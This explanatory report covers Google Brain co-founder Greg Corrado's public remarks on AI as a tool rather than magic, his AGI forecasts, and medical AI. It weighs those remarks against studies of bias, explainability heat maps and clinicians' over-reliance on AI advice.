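# Greg Corrado on AI hype and realistic expectations: talks and interviews

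## Who is Greg Corrado, and where has he spoken about AI?

Greg Corrado is an American neuroscientist and computer scientist who helped found Google Brain, the research team that brought neural networks into many of Google's products, and later led the company's research on AI for health. Since 2015 he has given talks and interviews about what AI can do and what people should expect of it. He repeatedly describes machine learning, software that learns a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules, as an engineering tool and not magic. He also repeatedly says that doctors need to understand and question a medical AI system before they rely on it. He built some of the systems he discusses, and his employer had products to sell.

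Corrado came to AI from neuroscience. According to *Greg S. Corrado*, his biography at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings technology companies together with civil society groups, he studied physics at Princeton and then did graduate work in neuroscience and computer science at Stanford. His 2007 doctoral thesis modelled how primates choose between options of different value. He then worked at IBM Research, according to the same biography, on large neural simulations and on neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate features of nerve cells. He moved to Google in 2010.

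A year later he started Google Brain with Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer, and Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist. In *Lessons in practical machine intelligence*, a set of slides from about 2016, Corrado described it as a three-person project that had grown to more than 100 researchers and engineers. In those years he worked on word2vec, a method that turns words into lists of numbers so that words with similar meanings get similar lists, and on TensorFlow, Google's free software for building machine learning systems. He also worked on RankBrain, which helps Google's search engine interpret queries it has not received before. He was the first to describe RankBrain publicly, to the Bloomberg reporter Jack Clark (2015) in *Google Turns Web Search Over to Artificial Intelligence Machines*.

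In the later 2010s he turned to medicine. TEDMED's *How doctors can help AI to revolutionize medicine*, the web page for his 2017 talk at that medical conference, calls him a principal scientist on Google's healthcare AI team. The latest dated job title found for him is from August 2023. GV, a venture capital arm of Google's parent company Alphabet, introduced him in its podcast episode *Being Human in the Age of AI* as Distinguished Scientist and Head of Health AI at Google Health. TEDMED's undated *Greg Corrado* gives him the same health title.

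It is unclear whether he still holds that post. His Google Research staff profile, *Greg Corrado*, lists several papers from 2025, but medical papers can appear years after the work was done. One of the listed papers reports a trial of AI for prioritising mammograms that enrolled its participants between March 2021 and May 2022. Some of his colleagues have moved on. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported in August 2026 that Dean was starting a company called Discovery Loop, and that Quoc Le, another early member of Google Brain, was joining him.

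### How he explains neural networks

Corrado gave his plainest account of AI to Alex Kantrowitz of BuzzFeed News, for the article *Finding The Meaning Of Artificial Intelligence At Google I/O*. Kantrowitz had asked other people at Google's annual developer conference to define AI without getting a plain answer, and one of them recommended that he interview someone else. The article is undated, but it describes a keynote in which Google Assistant booked a cinema ticket, a demonstration Google gave in May 2016.

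Corrado began by defining AI as "the art and science of making machines intelligent", then quickly narrowed the subject to machine learning. In his example, engineers give a computer many pictures in which someone has already identified the cats, and it learns from them to recognise cats in new pictures. It does this with a neural network, which Corrado explained by comparison with the brain. Each of the brain's billions of nerve cells makes a tiny decision from a little information, and intelligence emerges from all of them acting together. An artificial network replaces the cells with "individual mathematical functions that are not very bright".

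Each function, or unit, tests a small patch of pixels for something simple, such as whether the patch is all light or all dark, or whether it contains an edge and which way the edge points. In the usual design, a unit multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple curve. A unit with just two weights can work as a crude edge detector. Suppose its inputs are two neighbouring pixels, with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white, and its weights are −1 for the left pixel and +1 for the right. On an even grey patch, it computes 0.5 − 0.5 and outputs 0. Where a dark area on the left meets a light one on the right, it computes 0.9 − 0.1 and outputs 0.8.

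The units in the first layer pass their outputs to a second layer, whose units combine them and pass the results to the next. Edges can form corners and curves, which can form an eye or a wheel. After many layers, Corrado said, the network can tell whether an image shows a face, a car or a truck. "Deep learning" means machine learning with networks that have many such layers.

The network's weights start out random, so its first answers are worthless. During training, the software compares each answer with the correct one, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this over many examples. Corrado was referring to this process when he said that the functions "learn to coordinate." A unit in the first layer, for example, comes to detect edges because detecting them helps the layers above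 it.

The comparison with the brain has limits. Kantrowitz paraphrased Corrado as saying that the network's design mirrors the human brain, but in his own slides from about the same time, Corrado described Google Brain as "not a neural simulation project" and defined deep learning as a collection of simple, trainable mathematical functions. He had worked on neural simulations at IBM, so he made this distinction deliberately.

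A large language model (LLM) is also a neural network, but it trains on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, so it produces new language instead of a label. Corrado described this difference to GV in 2023 as pattern recognition "versus pattern production and continuation".

### The cat experiment

Google Brain first became widely known for a network that learned to detect cats from unlabelled pictures. Corrado was one of eight co-authors of the paper describing it, *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011), which appeared at a machine learning conference in 2012. Labelled pictures are expensive, and earlier attempts to learn from unlabelled ones had mostly produced detectors for simple things such as edges. The team suspected that the networks and datasets had been too small.

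So they built a much larger network, with a billion adjustable connections. Other large networks of the time had around 10 million. By their own comparison, the human visual cortex was still about a million times bigger. They trained the network for three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores, using one 200-by-200-pixel frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos.

Without labels there is no correct answer to compare with, so the training needed a different target. The team used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a set of features and then tries to rebuild the input from them. Theirs had three stages stacked on top of each other, and for each stage the training looked for weights that made this quantity small, summed over all the examples:

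‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx)²)

Here x is the input, which has no label such as "cat", W₁ holds the weights that turn it into features, and W₂ holds the weights that turn the features back into an input. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term runs over "pooling" units, each of which combines a group of neighbouring features with fixed weights Hⱼ. This term favours having few groups active at once, which encourages similar features to form a group, so that a pooling unit still responds when a shape shifts a little. The constant λ, set at 0.1, balances the two terms, and ε is a small constant.

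The researchers used labels only afterwards, to find out what the network had learned. They showed it 37,000 test images, of which 13,026 were faces, and checked how well each unit separated faces from everything else. Always answering "no face" would have been right 64.8% of the time. The best unit scored 81.7%, compared with 74% for the best of 100,000 simple filters. In similar tests, the best unit for cat faces scored 74.8% and the best for human bodies 76.7%, while simple filters scored 67 to 68%.

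These effects are real but more modest than the experiment's fame suggests. The cat unit was ten percentage points more accurate than always answering "no". The researchers also chose the best unit and its detection threshold using the same images they scored it on, which somewhat inflates the result. In their most convincing check, they removed the training images in which a standard face detector found a face, then retrained the network. Its accuracy on faces fell to 72.5%, no better than the simple filters, so the original network had evidently learned about faces from the faces in its training images.

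Le and colleagues then tried the network on a more practical task, sorting photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into about 22,000 categories. They used the labels to adjust the whole network, which reached 15.8% accuracy. The best earlier result was 9.3%, and random guessing would have scored under 0.005%. But the same network reached 13.6% without first training on unlabelled images. The comparison with earlier work is rough because the test images differed, but most of the improvement seems to have come from training a big network on labelled data.

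In *5 Q's for Greg Corrado*, an interview for the Center for Data Innovation from 2016 or later, Joshua New asked what the cat system had in common with RankBrain. Corrado replied that they shared very little beyond the use of deep neural networks. He called the cat system "really a science experiment" to see whether a network could discover basic concepts without guidance. It could, but he thought that this did not lead naturally to any practical application, whereas RankBrain had a specific practical goal from the start.

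That reading is fair to the cat detector, but perhaps too modest about the project as a whole. To train the network, the team had written software called DistBelief, the predecessor of TensorFlow. It spread each copy of the network over 169 machines, ran several copies at once on different portions of the data, and combined their results through shared servers.

### Talks and interviews

The table below lists his main public appearances. Only one has a full transcript, a 2023 conversation with GV that runs to about 40 minutes. New published questions and answers edited for clarity. For most of the others, reporters chose which of his sentences to quote. Google (2016) published his remarks in Chinese on its China blog, without his English wording.

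This report relies on press coverage for his appearance at Google's 2018 developer conference. The Next Web (2018) reported his and a colleague's answers about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of thinking. Android Authority's *AI raced out of the blocks at Google I/O 2018* (2018) named the other speakers as Diane Greene and Fei-Fei Li, both then at Google Cloud. GV's *Greg Corrado, Google* (2019) summarizes his first podcast appearance in one sentence. The Wall Street Journal quoted him in a July 2023 article about Google's medical AI, including Med-PaLM 2, an LLM adapted to answer medical questions. Google also lists short talks by him at The Check Up, its yearly health event, in 2023 and 2024.

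| Date | Occasion | Subject | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Bloomberg interview with Clark | RankBrain | Quotations only |
| May 2016 (inferred) | BuzzFeed News interview at Google I/O | What AI and neural networks are | Quotations only |
| 2016 or later | Center for Data Innovation interview with New | RankBrain, the cat experiment, TensorFlow | Edited transcript |
| 24 October 2016 | Google China blog | AI as a technical means | Quotations only, in Chinese |
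| 2017 | TEDMED talk | Doctors and AI | Summary and one quotation; no transcript |
| May 2018 | Google I/O panel | Whether machines can think | Quotations only, in The Next Web and elsewhere |
| 27 November 2019 | GV podcast | Machine learning in medicine | Summary; no transcript |
| 2023 | The Check Up | Taking health AI from research into use | Summary from Google; no transcript |
| July 2023 | Wall Street Journal article | Med-PaLM 2 | Quotations only |
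| 2 August 2023 | GV podcast | Safety of AI in healthcare | Full transcript |
| 2024 | The Check Up | Generative AI research with hospital partners | Summary from Google; no transcript |

Six of these eleven appearances were on platforms owned by Google or its parent company. Hosts there had little reason to press him on Google's claims, and the GV interviewers described themselves on air as AI enthusiasts. His cautions carry some weight in that setting because he volunteered them, but his optimism deserves a little more scrutiny.

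Corrado has no known talks or interviews from 2025 or 2026. Google names other speakers for the individual talks at The Check Up in 2025, including Yossi Matias and Joelle Barral, but does not name him. His known public remarks end in 2024, before the current generation of AI models.

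## What did he mean by calling machine learning a tool and not magic?

The earliest known version of the phrase comes from Corrado's October 2015 interview about RankBrain, the part of Google's search engine that interprets unfamiliar queries. Machine learning, he told Clark, "isn't just a magic syrup that you pour onto a problem". He was explaining why adding RankBrain to search had taken a year. About five engineers started the work, and dozens more people joined after Amit Singhal, the senior vice president of search, approved RankBrain for all of Google search in early 2015. The team took a long time to make sure the system ranked things correctly.

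### How RankBrain works

About 15% of the queries Google received each day were new to it. A search engine that relies on matching exact words, or on what earlier searchers clicked, has little information to use for these queries. RankBrain turns words and phrases into vectors, which are lists of numbers, much as word2vec does. It can then match an unfamiliar phrase to familiar ones with similar numbers.

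Clark gave the example "What's the title of the consumer at the highest level of a food chain?" A "consumer" is usually a shopper, but here it is an animal that eats other living things. Clark did not describe the calculation, but a toy version shows the principle. Suppose each word gets two numbers, one for its link with nature and one for its link with shopping:

- predator: (0.9, 0.1)
- shopper: (0.1, 0.9)
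- consumer: (0.6, 0.6)
- food chain: (1.0, 0.0)

A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖). It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. On its own, "consumer" scores 0.78 with both "predator" and "shopper", so the word is ambiguous. Averaging its vector with the one for "food chain" gives (0.8, 0.3), which scores 0.97 with "predator" and only 0.45 with "shopper". The search engine can then rank pages about predators higher. Real systems use far longer vectors, and training sets the numbers, which rarely have such clear meanings.

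RankBrain was one of the "hundreds" of signals Google combined to rank pages, and within a few months it had become the third most important. Corrado said the other signals came from the insights of search specialists and involved no learning. When New asked why RankBrain was preferable to traditional methods, Corrado replied that it complemented them.

Google also compared RankBrain with its own search engineers. It showed them some pages and asked which one its search engine would rank first. The engineers guessed correctly 70% of the time and RankBrain 80%. The test measured agreement with Google's existing ranking, not whether people found what they wanted.

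The interview was also good publicity. Corrado said that RankBrain had gone better than the team expected, and that turning it off would harm users as much as leaving out half of Wikipedia's pages. That comparison came from Google's internal experiments, which outsiders could not check.

### Three claims behind the slogan

He repeated the point a few weeks later in Tokyo, at a Google press event titled "The Magic in the Machine" (China Daily, 2015). Inquirer Technology's *Google strengthens machine learning efforts to define future services* (2015) quotes him as saying, "It isn't magic." He called machine learning a new way of building software and said it does not work automatically. The slogan reappeared in Corrado's slides for a neuroscience meeting in Lausanne in May 2016, and in the headline of the Google China blog that October. Together, these appearances contain three separate claims.

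Corrado meant partly that machine learning suits some parts of a product and not others. When BuzzFeed News asked how machine learning had booked a cinema ticket in Google's demonstration, he said that it had done only part of the job. Programmers can write ordinary code that retrieves film times perfectly, so the system doesn't need to learn that task "in some soft, squishy way". Learning is for steps that need intuition, such as working out what the customer is asking for. A learned system makes a good guess from past examples, and some guesses will be wrong. That is acceptable when no exact rule exists, but it makes learning a poor way to retrieve published film times.

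Corrado's colleague Jeff Dean was more ambitious. High Scalability's *Jeff Dean on Large-Scale Deep Learning at Google* reports that Google found it could replace a collection of subsystems with one more general learned system. The two positions are compatible up to a point. Several steps in speech recognition were already approximate, so replacing them with one network loses little, but film times need to be exact.

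Corrado also claimed that each product needs its own data and design. On the China blog he gave the example of Google Assistant, which gives directions, finds information and translates. All these services used machine learning, he said, but their models and data differed, so each needed its own specialists. This was an accurate account of engineering in 2016, but it holds up less well today than his other two claims. A single LLM can now translate, summarise, answer questions and write code using the same weights. There was a hint of this in his Lausanne slides, where he listed uses of deep learning from speech recognition to online advertising under the heading "Surprisingly General". The same method worked for all of them, but engineers still had to train a separate network for each.

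Corrado also told the China blog that the industry's biggest difficulty was a shortage of engineers who truly understood the technology, and of inventive people with business sense. He wanted engineers to work with people from other fields, since few engineers have that breadth themselves. Dean's figures support him on the shortage of engineers. In a 2016 article by the technology journalist Steven Levy, excerpted by the Lowy Institute, Dean estimated that only a few thousand of Google's 25,000 engineers were proficient in machine learning.

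The same article illustrates the skill involved with an early version of Smart Reply, which suggests short answers to emails and often proposed "I love you" when its confidence was low. Corrado said that this was no software bug but "an error in what we asked it to do". The code worked as intended, and a person had to notice that it had been given the wrong task. He was blunter with the Swiss newspaper Le Temps (Dessibourg and Meyer, 2016, *Je suis impatient de pouvoir faire vraiment confiance aux machines*). When the reporters brought up a system that had gone astray on Twitter by imitating what it had learned, probably Microsoft's chatbot Tay, he answered only that doing machine learning well is incredibly difficult.

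### How much does data matter?

In Tokyo, Corrado compared machine learning to a rocket engine and data to its fuel, though he added that the model and the computation also mattered. Eleven months later he told the China blog that the quantity of data had become less important since about 2010, that more data would not necessarily help, and that the secret lay in people's ideas and in computing. His example was AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that had learned the board game Go from public records of games and had beaten a champion that March. Some of his qualifications may have disappeared in the translation into Chinese, but the change of emphasis is still striking.

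Other Google slides, from 2015 or later, instead state that results improve with more data, bigger models and more computation. The training of LLMs has borne this out. In 2022 DeepMind trained a language model with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It outperformed an earlier DeepMind model that was four times larger but had trained on only 300 billion tokens, using about the same amount of computation. The 2016 remark was therefore wrong as a general statement about data, although returns do diminish, since each doubling of the text brings a smaller gain than the last. AlphaGo is a weaker example than it looks, because its engineers generated more data by having it play against itself, and it learned from millions of positions in those games.

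Corrado may have meant only that Google's private data gave it no special advantage. A US court later considered that question in the antitrust case over Google's search business and, for search, found the opposite. According to the ruling, as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*, more user data improves search quality, which attracts more users and advertisers. But Tech Policy Press' *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google* quotes the court's finding that the evidence did not show Google's generative AI to be better because of its greater access to user data.

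### His 2018 answer about AGI

On a panel at Google's developer conference in May 2018, Corrado was asked whether AGI was close and said, "I really don't think so." According to The Next Web's *Google's top AI scientists* (2018), he added that neural networks had finally solved image recognition, but that this was only "a tiny sliver" of what goes into intelligence, and "We haven't even scratched the surface." Synced's *Fei-Fei Li at Google I/O* (2018) reports that in the same answer he said engineers could build a toy that imitates a cat's meow, but not a system that could walk out of a forest by itself.

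In this answer, Corrado forecast that AGI was not about to arrive and judged that the field had captured little of intelligence. The forecast was right. More than eight years later, even people who expect AGI very soon still place it in the future. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They think so largely because the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's AI progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly thanks to AI itself. Even if AGI arrives on that timeline, it will have come almost ten years after Corrado's answer, which is too long to count as "on the verge". Other forecasts are later, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, notes that many sceptics remain.

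It was also a common view at the time. AI researchers surveyed for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2018) gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at every task within 45 years. In the same year, the writer Martin Ford asked prominent researchers for a date. Their average guess was 2099, according to Luckbox's *When Will Science Achieve AI*, although several thought it could happen within 20 years. Corrado gave no date, so his forecast was harder to prove wrong than theirs.

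The judgement about the surface is harder to defend, and the clearest evidence against it comes from mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve something like a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. It did this with neural networks, the same basic technology that Corrado was discussing. Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, eleven months before he spoke.

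His own list of unsolved problems is a fairer test than mathematics, which he did not mention. In 2016 he told Dessibourg and Meyer that the field was waiting for a breakthrough in learning without a teacher. He also wanted machines that could learn from a few examples and understand what a speaker means even when the words are not quite right. LLMs have made great progress on all of these. They learn mostly from unlabelled text, can often pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt, and cope well with loose wording. He also correctly predicted that spoken interaction with machines would take off within ten years. But if LLMs could make that much progress on his list in a decade, the field had more than scratched the surface in 2018, even if nobody could tell at the time.

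Some of the evidence against his view concerns the very ability he thought was solved. In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 questions about pictures, such as how many eggs some trays can hold. They kept a question only if three people independently got it right. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% when given three tries at each question, and no model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions. The researchers also removed questions that were easy for models, so these scores are a poor guide to how often AI misreads an ordinary photograph, but they do show that large gaps between people and models remain. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a wider gap on puzzles that require repeated looking, such as counting the regions in a drawing. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 puzzles.

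Models do at least as well as people at some visual tasks. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions about relations between objects, such as which one is closer, compared with 87.2% for people. The comparison is approximate because the model and the people answered different subsets of the questions.

Corrado treated recognition as finished and most of the rest of intelligence as barely begun, but that picture has nearly reversed. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 wrong answers by 24 models to questions that require visual intuition. Perception accounted for 53% of the failures and abstract reasoning for only 5%. Perception had more chances to go wrong because the questions were visual, but the low figure for reasoning would have been surprising in 2018. Neither proofs nor picture puzzles can show whether a machine could walk out of a forest, which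 takes a body as well as a mind.

### Can a company scientist's caution also be marketing?

One objection is that this modesty was good for Google. Fortune's *4 Big Takeaways From Google's I/O Developer Conference Today* (2018) observed that the company had "a lot to lose" if the public came to see AI in a bad light. A tool is less frightening than a thinking machine, and a company can sell it. On the China blog, Corrado followed his remarks about tools and talent with Google's plans to offer machine learning through its cloud service. The last slide of his Lausanne talk says that machine learning is a tool, and then that Google hopes to make TensorFlow the "tool of choice". Playing down the value of data was also convenient for a company that held so much of it and already faced questions about monopoly. When Le Temps asked whether TensorFlow would create a new monopoly, he said no, because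 anyone could copy and change the software. That was true of the software, but Google did not share its data and computers along with it.

The best reply is that a motive does not make a statement false, and much of what he said can be checked without trusting him. Researchers outside Google also thought in 2018 that AGI was a long way off, and programmers can see why film times belong in a database. Someone who only wanted to sell the product would also be unlikely to tell customers that it is incredibly difficult to use well. The objection is strongest where only Google had the evidence, as with the effect of switching off RankBrain, and where his view suited the company and later turned out to be wrong, as with the value of more data.

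## What does he say doctors need before they can trust medical AI?

Corrado made his boldest medical forecast in his 2017 TEDMED talk, telling an audience of medical professionals that doctors who use AI to help them make decisions will see their "healing powers" grow more than in the whole of the previous century. He compared practising medicine to weathering "an information hurricane", and called AI the best chance to "tame the data beast" and provide enough care to meet demand. Sturtz (2018) quoted these lines in *The Doc Bot Will See You Now*, an article for Men's Health that Pulse Nigeria reprinted as *12 ways artificial intelligence can make you a healthier man*. TEDMED's wording differs slightly, applying the forecast to doctors who "embrace AI".

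Nobody can score this forecast, because it has no date and no measure. It is also ambiguous. Corrado may have meant that AI would add more to medicine than all the advances of the century before the talk, including insulin, antibiotics and organ transplants, or only that medicine would improve faster than it had at any time since 1917. There is no evidence yet of a gain as large as the first reading implies, and testing the second would require an agreed measure of healing power.

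One testable part of the forecast is whether doctors do better with AI than without it. The early results were mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes a randomized study in which access to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. A later trial found a modest improvement on patient care tasks. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone. This does not refute Corrado, because a doctor can gain a lot from AI without outperforming it. But he was forecasting what doctors could do with AI as an aid, and the review gives little evidence that doctors improve on what AI does alone.

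### Bias depends on the use

When Corrado spoke to GV in August 2023, he said much more about the conditions for using medical AI safely, beginning with bias. He said a machine learning system imitates its training data, so it can repeat whatever was wrong with how doctors chose and treated patients in the past. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, gives an example in Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. If doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a model trained on their records may learn to predict a lower risk for women.

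Corrado doesn't believe anyone can show that a system is free of bias for every possible application. Developers can only check whether it serves patients fairly in a specific use, such as screening for breast cancer with mammograms. They compare the people in the training data with the people who will use the service, look for groups or conditions with too few examples, add more, and measure again. When they extend the system to new patients or a new task, they have to extend the data and the measurements too.

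Whether a system is biased can depend on which patients it is used for. Suppose a system finds 90% of cancers in women over 50 but only 70% in younger women. In a programme that screens only women over 50, this difference harms nobody. If a hospital then uses it to screen women of 40, the same software will miss three in ten of their cancers, which makes it biased against them. Corrado also acknowledged that fixing such gaps conflicts with patients' privacy, because representative data means collecting more from them.

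### Robustness and what happened in Thailand

Corrado uses "robustness" to mean how well a system responds to cases somewhat or very unlike those it has seen before. He said current systems usually do well on familiar cases but may behave unpredictably on unusual ones. His main remedy was to keep monitoring a system after its release, as makers of medical devices already do.

Google had learned some of this from difficulties with a system it began testing in Thailand in 2018. The system examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels that can cause blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and only 200 retina specialists. Patients could wait ten weeks for a result, which the system was meant to deliver in under ten minutes.

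*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how nurses at eleven clinics used the system. The researchers visited over eight months, watching screenings and interviewing the nurses. For safety, the system did not grade poor photographs. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and it rejected more than a fifth of their images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse said her clinic had managed only ten patients in two hours.

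The system also helped. One nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own, and Emma Beede, the Google researcher who led the study, called her "unstoppable" with the tool. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team also began having eye specialists review the rejected images alongside the patients' records, instead of automatically sending every such patient to an ophthalmologist.

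Observation and interviews can reveal problems like these, but they cannot measure a system's accuracy. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, measured accuracy in 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics between December 2018 and March 2020. The software caught 91.4% of the cases that threatened patients' sight, while the retina specialists who checked the images caught 84.8%. False alarms were about equally common. So the system could outperform specialists at reading the photographs and still disrupt a clinic in ways that a laboratory test of accuracy would have missed.

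The best example of the monitoring Corrado wanted comes from India, where the same product had screened 600,000 patients. Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, took a random sample of patients from 45 sites and had US ophthalmologists regrade their photographs. Of the 3,941 patients with usable photographs, 146 had severe disease. The software recognised 97% of these as severe and rated the rest as moderate, which still meant a referral, so it missed none of the 146. These figures exclude the roughly 13% of sampled patients whose photographs were too poor to grade.

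The Indian figures also show why a doctor needs to know which patients a tool was tested on. The software correctly flagged about 142 people as having severe disease and wrongly flagged about 137 (3.6%) of the 3,795 others, so only about half of its warnings were correct. In a specialist clinic where a fifth of the patients had severe disease, 87% of the warnings would be correct at the same error rates. A doctor who moved between the two settings without knowing this would trust its warnings too much or too little.

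### Explaining the system and explaining the case

Corrado considers both transparency and explainability essential in medicine, though people often use the two words interchangeably. Transparency concerns how the whole system was built, what data went into it, what its makers intended it for and how well it performs, while explainability concerns a single answer. For systems that write text, he added groundedness, meaning that the output keeps to the facts of the case.

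Corrado illustrated explainability with a chest X-ray. The system finds something suspicious and flags the image for a radiologist, who asks what is suspicious about it. The system then marks the part of the image that led to the warning and drafts a short description of what is unusual there. The radiologist checks whether that area really looks abnormal and whether it is abnormal in the way described, then makes a decision by weighing the finding with everything else about the patient, much of which is "well beyond the scope of any modern AI". Corrado said the explanation should resemble one from a colleague, rather than a complete but useless list of the billions of calculations behind the answer.

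He had been confident for years that such explanations were possible. At Google's 2018 developer conference, he called the idea that deep learning is a black box a "pathology", according to The Next Web. "It really isn't," he said. He explained that researchers hadn't studied how neural networks worked because for a long time the networks hadn't worked well, but that there were now many tools for examining them. He wanted companies to share these tools rather than keep them in "walled gardens".

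Google's eye researchers published a test of one such tool that December. Sayres and Krause (2018), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models*, presented it as a way to make the model "transparent and trusted", though in Corrado's later terms it was explainability. The tool draws a heat map over the photograph using a method called integrated gradients. It starts with a blank image x′, fades in the real image x, and records how strongly the model's score F responds to each pixel along the way. Pixel i receives this much credit:

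(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 (the blank image) to 1 (the real one). The pixels' credits add up to the difference between the model's scores for the two images. If the model gives the blank image a disease score of 0.1 and the patient's photograph 0.9, the credits total 0.8, and the map highlights the pixels with the most credit. A doctor can see which parts of the photograph contributed most to the score, but has to work out why they matter.

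In the experiment, reported in *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), nine ophthalmologists each graded 1,804 photographs on a five-step scale. On diseased eyes they chose the right grade 47.5% of the time without help, 56.9% when they saw the model's grades, and 61.5% when they also saw heat maps. The model alone scored 57.5%. These results seem to support Corrado's view only in part. For most cases the heat maps added nothing beyond the grades, and Ophthalmology 360 reports that they made doctors less accurate on eyes without the disease. Perhaps a highlighted patch encourages a doctor to see a problem where there isn't one.

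### Do explanations expose a bad system?

A harder test of an explanation is whether it helps a doctor notice that the AI is wrong. In a randomized trial published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They saw some cases without AI, some with a reasonably accurate model and some with one the team had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also received heat maps as explanations.

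Some of these biases should have been easy to spot. One model tended to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, and its heat map highlighted low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. Another linked being overweight to heart failure, and Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that its map highlighted body fat.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73% without AI |
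|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven lost points, and even that may have been chance. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. The study used survey cases, and clinicians might take more care with a real patient, but the result is a serious problem for anyone who relies on heat maps as a safeguard.

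It is weaker evidence against Corrado, because his radiologist also gets a description in words. "Suspicious because of low bone density" is easier to reject than a coloured patch over the ribs. Still, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, finds that neither visual nor written explanations consistently reduce over-reliance, and that they sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also notes that people defer to AI more when its answer is hard to check. Explanations probably help most when they make the answer quick to check, as with a visible spot on a scan.

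Corrado says that doctors "really need" explanations to know when to trust a system. In Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*, the computer scientist Regina Barzilay, who works on AI for mammograms, agrees with him that the black box is "a myth", but she denies that doctors must understand how a system reaches its decisions. Medicine already uses plenty of technology that clinicians do not understand. The Michigan trial supports Barzilay, since clinicians who could see what a biased model was relying on did hardly any better than those who could not. Testing the model on patients over 80 before its release would have exposed the bias far more reliably, and publishing the results is part of what Corrado calls transparency.

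Corrado was right in 2018 that researchers had tools for looking inside neural networks. But doctors need an explanation of a specific answer that they can use to catch a mistake, and the tools of the time did not provide one.

### When trust comes too easily

Corrado likes a saying of his Google colleague Karen DeSalvo, that "healthcare moves at the speed of trust". He explained that patients have to trust their doctor, and the doctor has to trust the tools. He was most encouraged by how quickly that trust could develop in practice. Once people could use the technology themselves, see that it helped and question its results, the conversation changed "far more rapidly than I expected".

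But seeing a tool work can also make people trust it too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The product was imaginary and made errors unusually often, so these numbers do not carry over to a real clinic, but the experiment shows that a run of correct suggestions can lead even experts to accept wrong ones.

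Training in AI does not remove the problem. Researchers in Pakistan recruited 44 doctors in the summer of 2025 for *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice on three cases. This group averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment.

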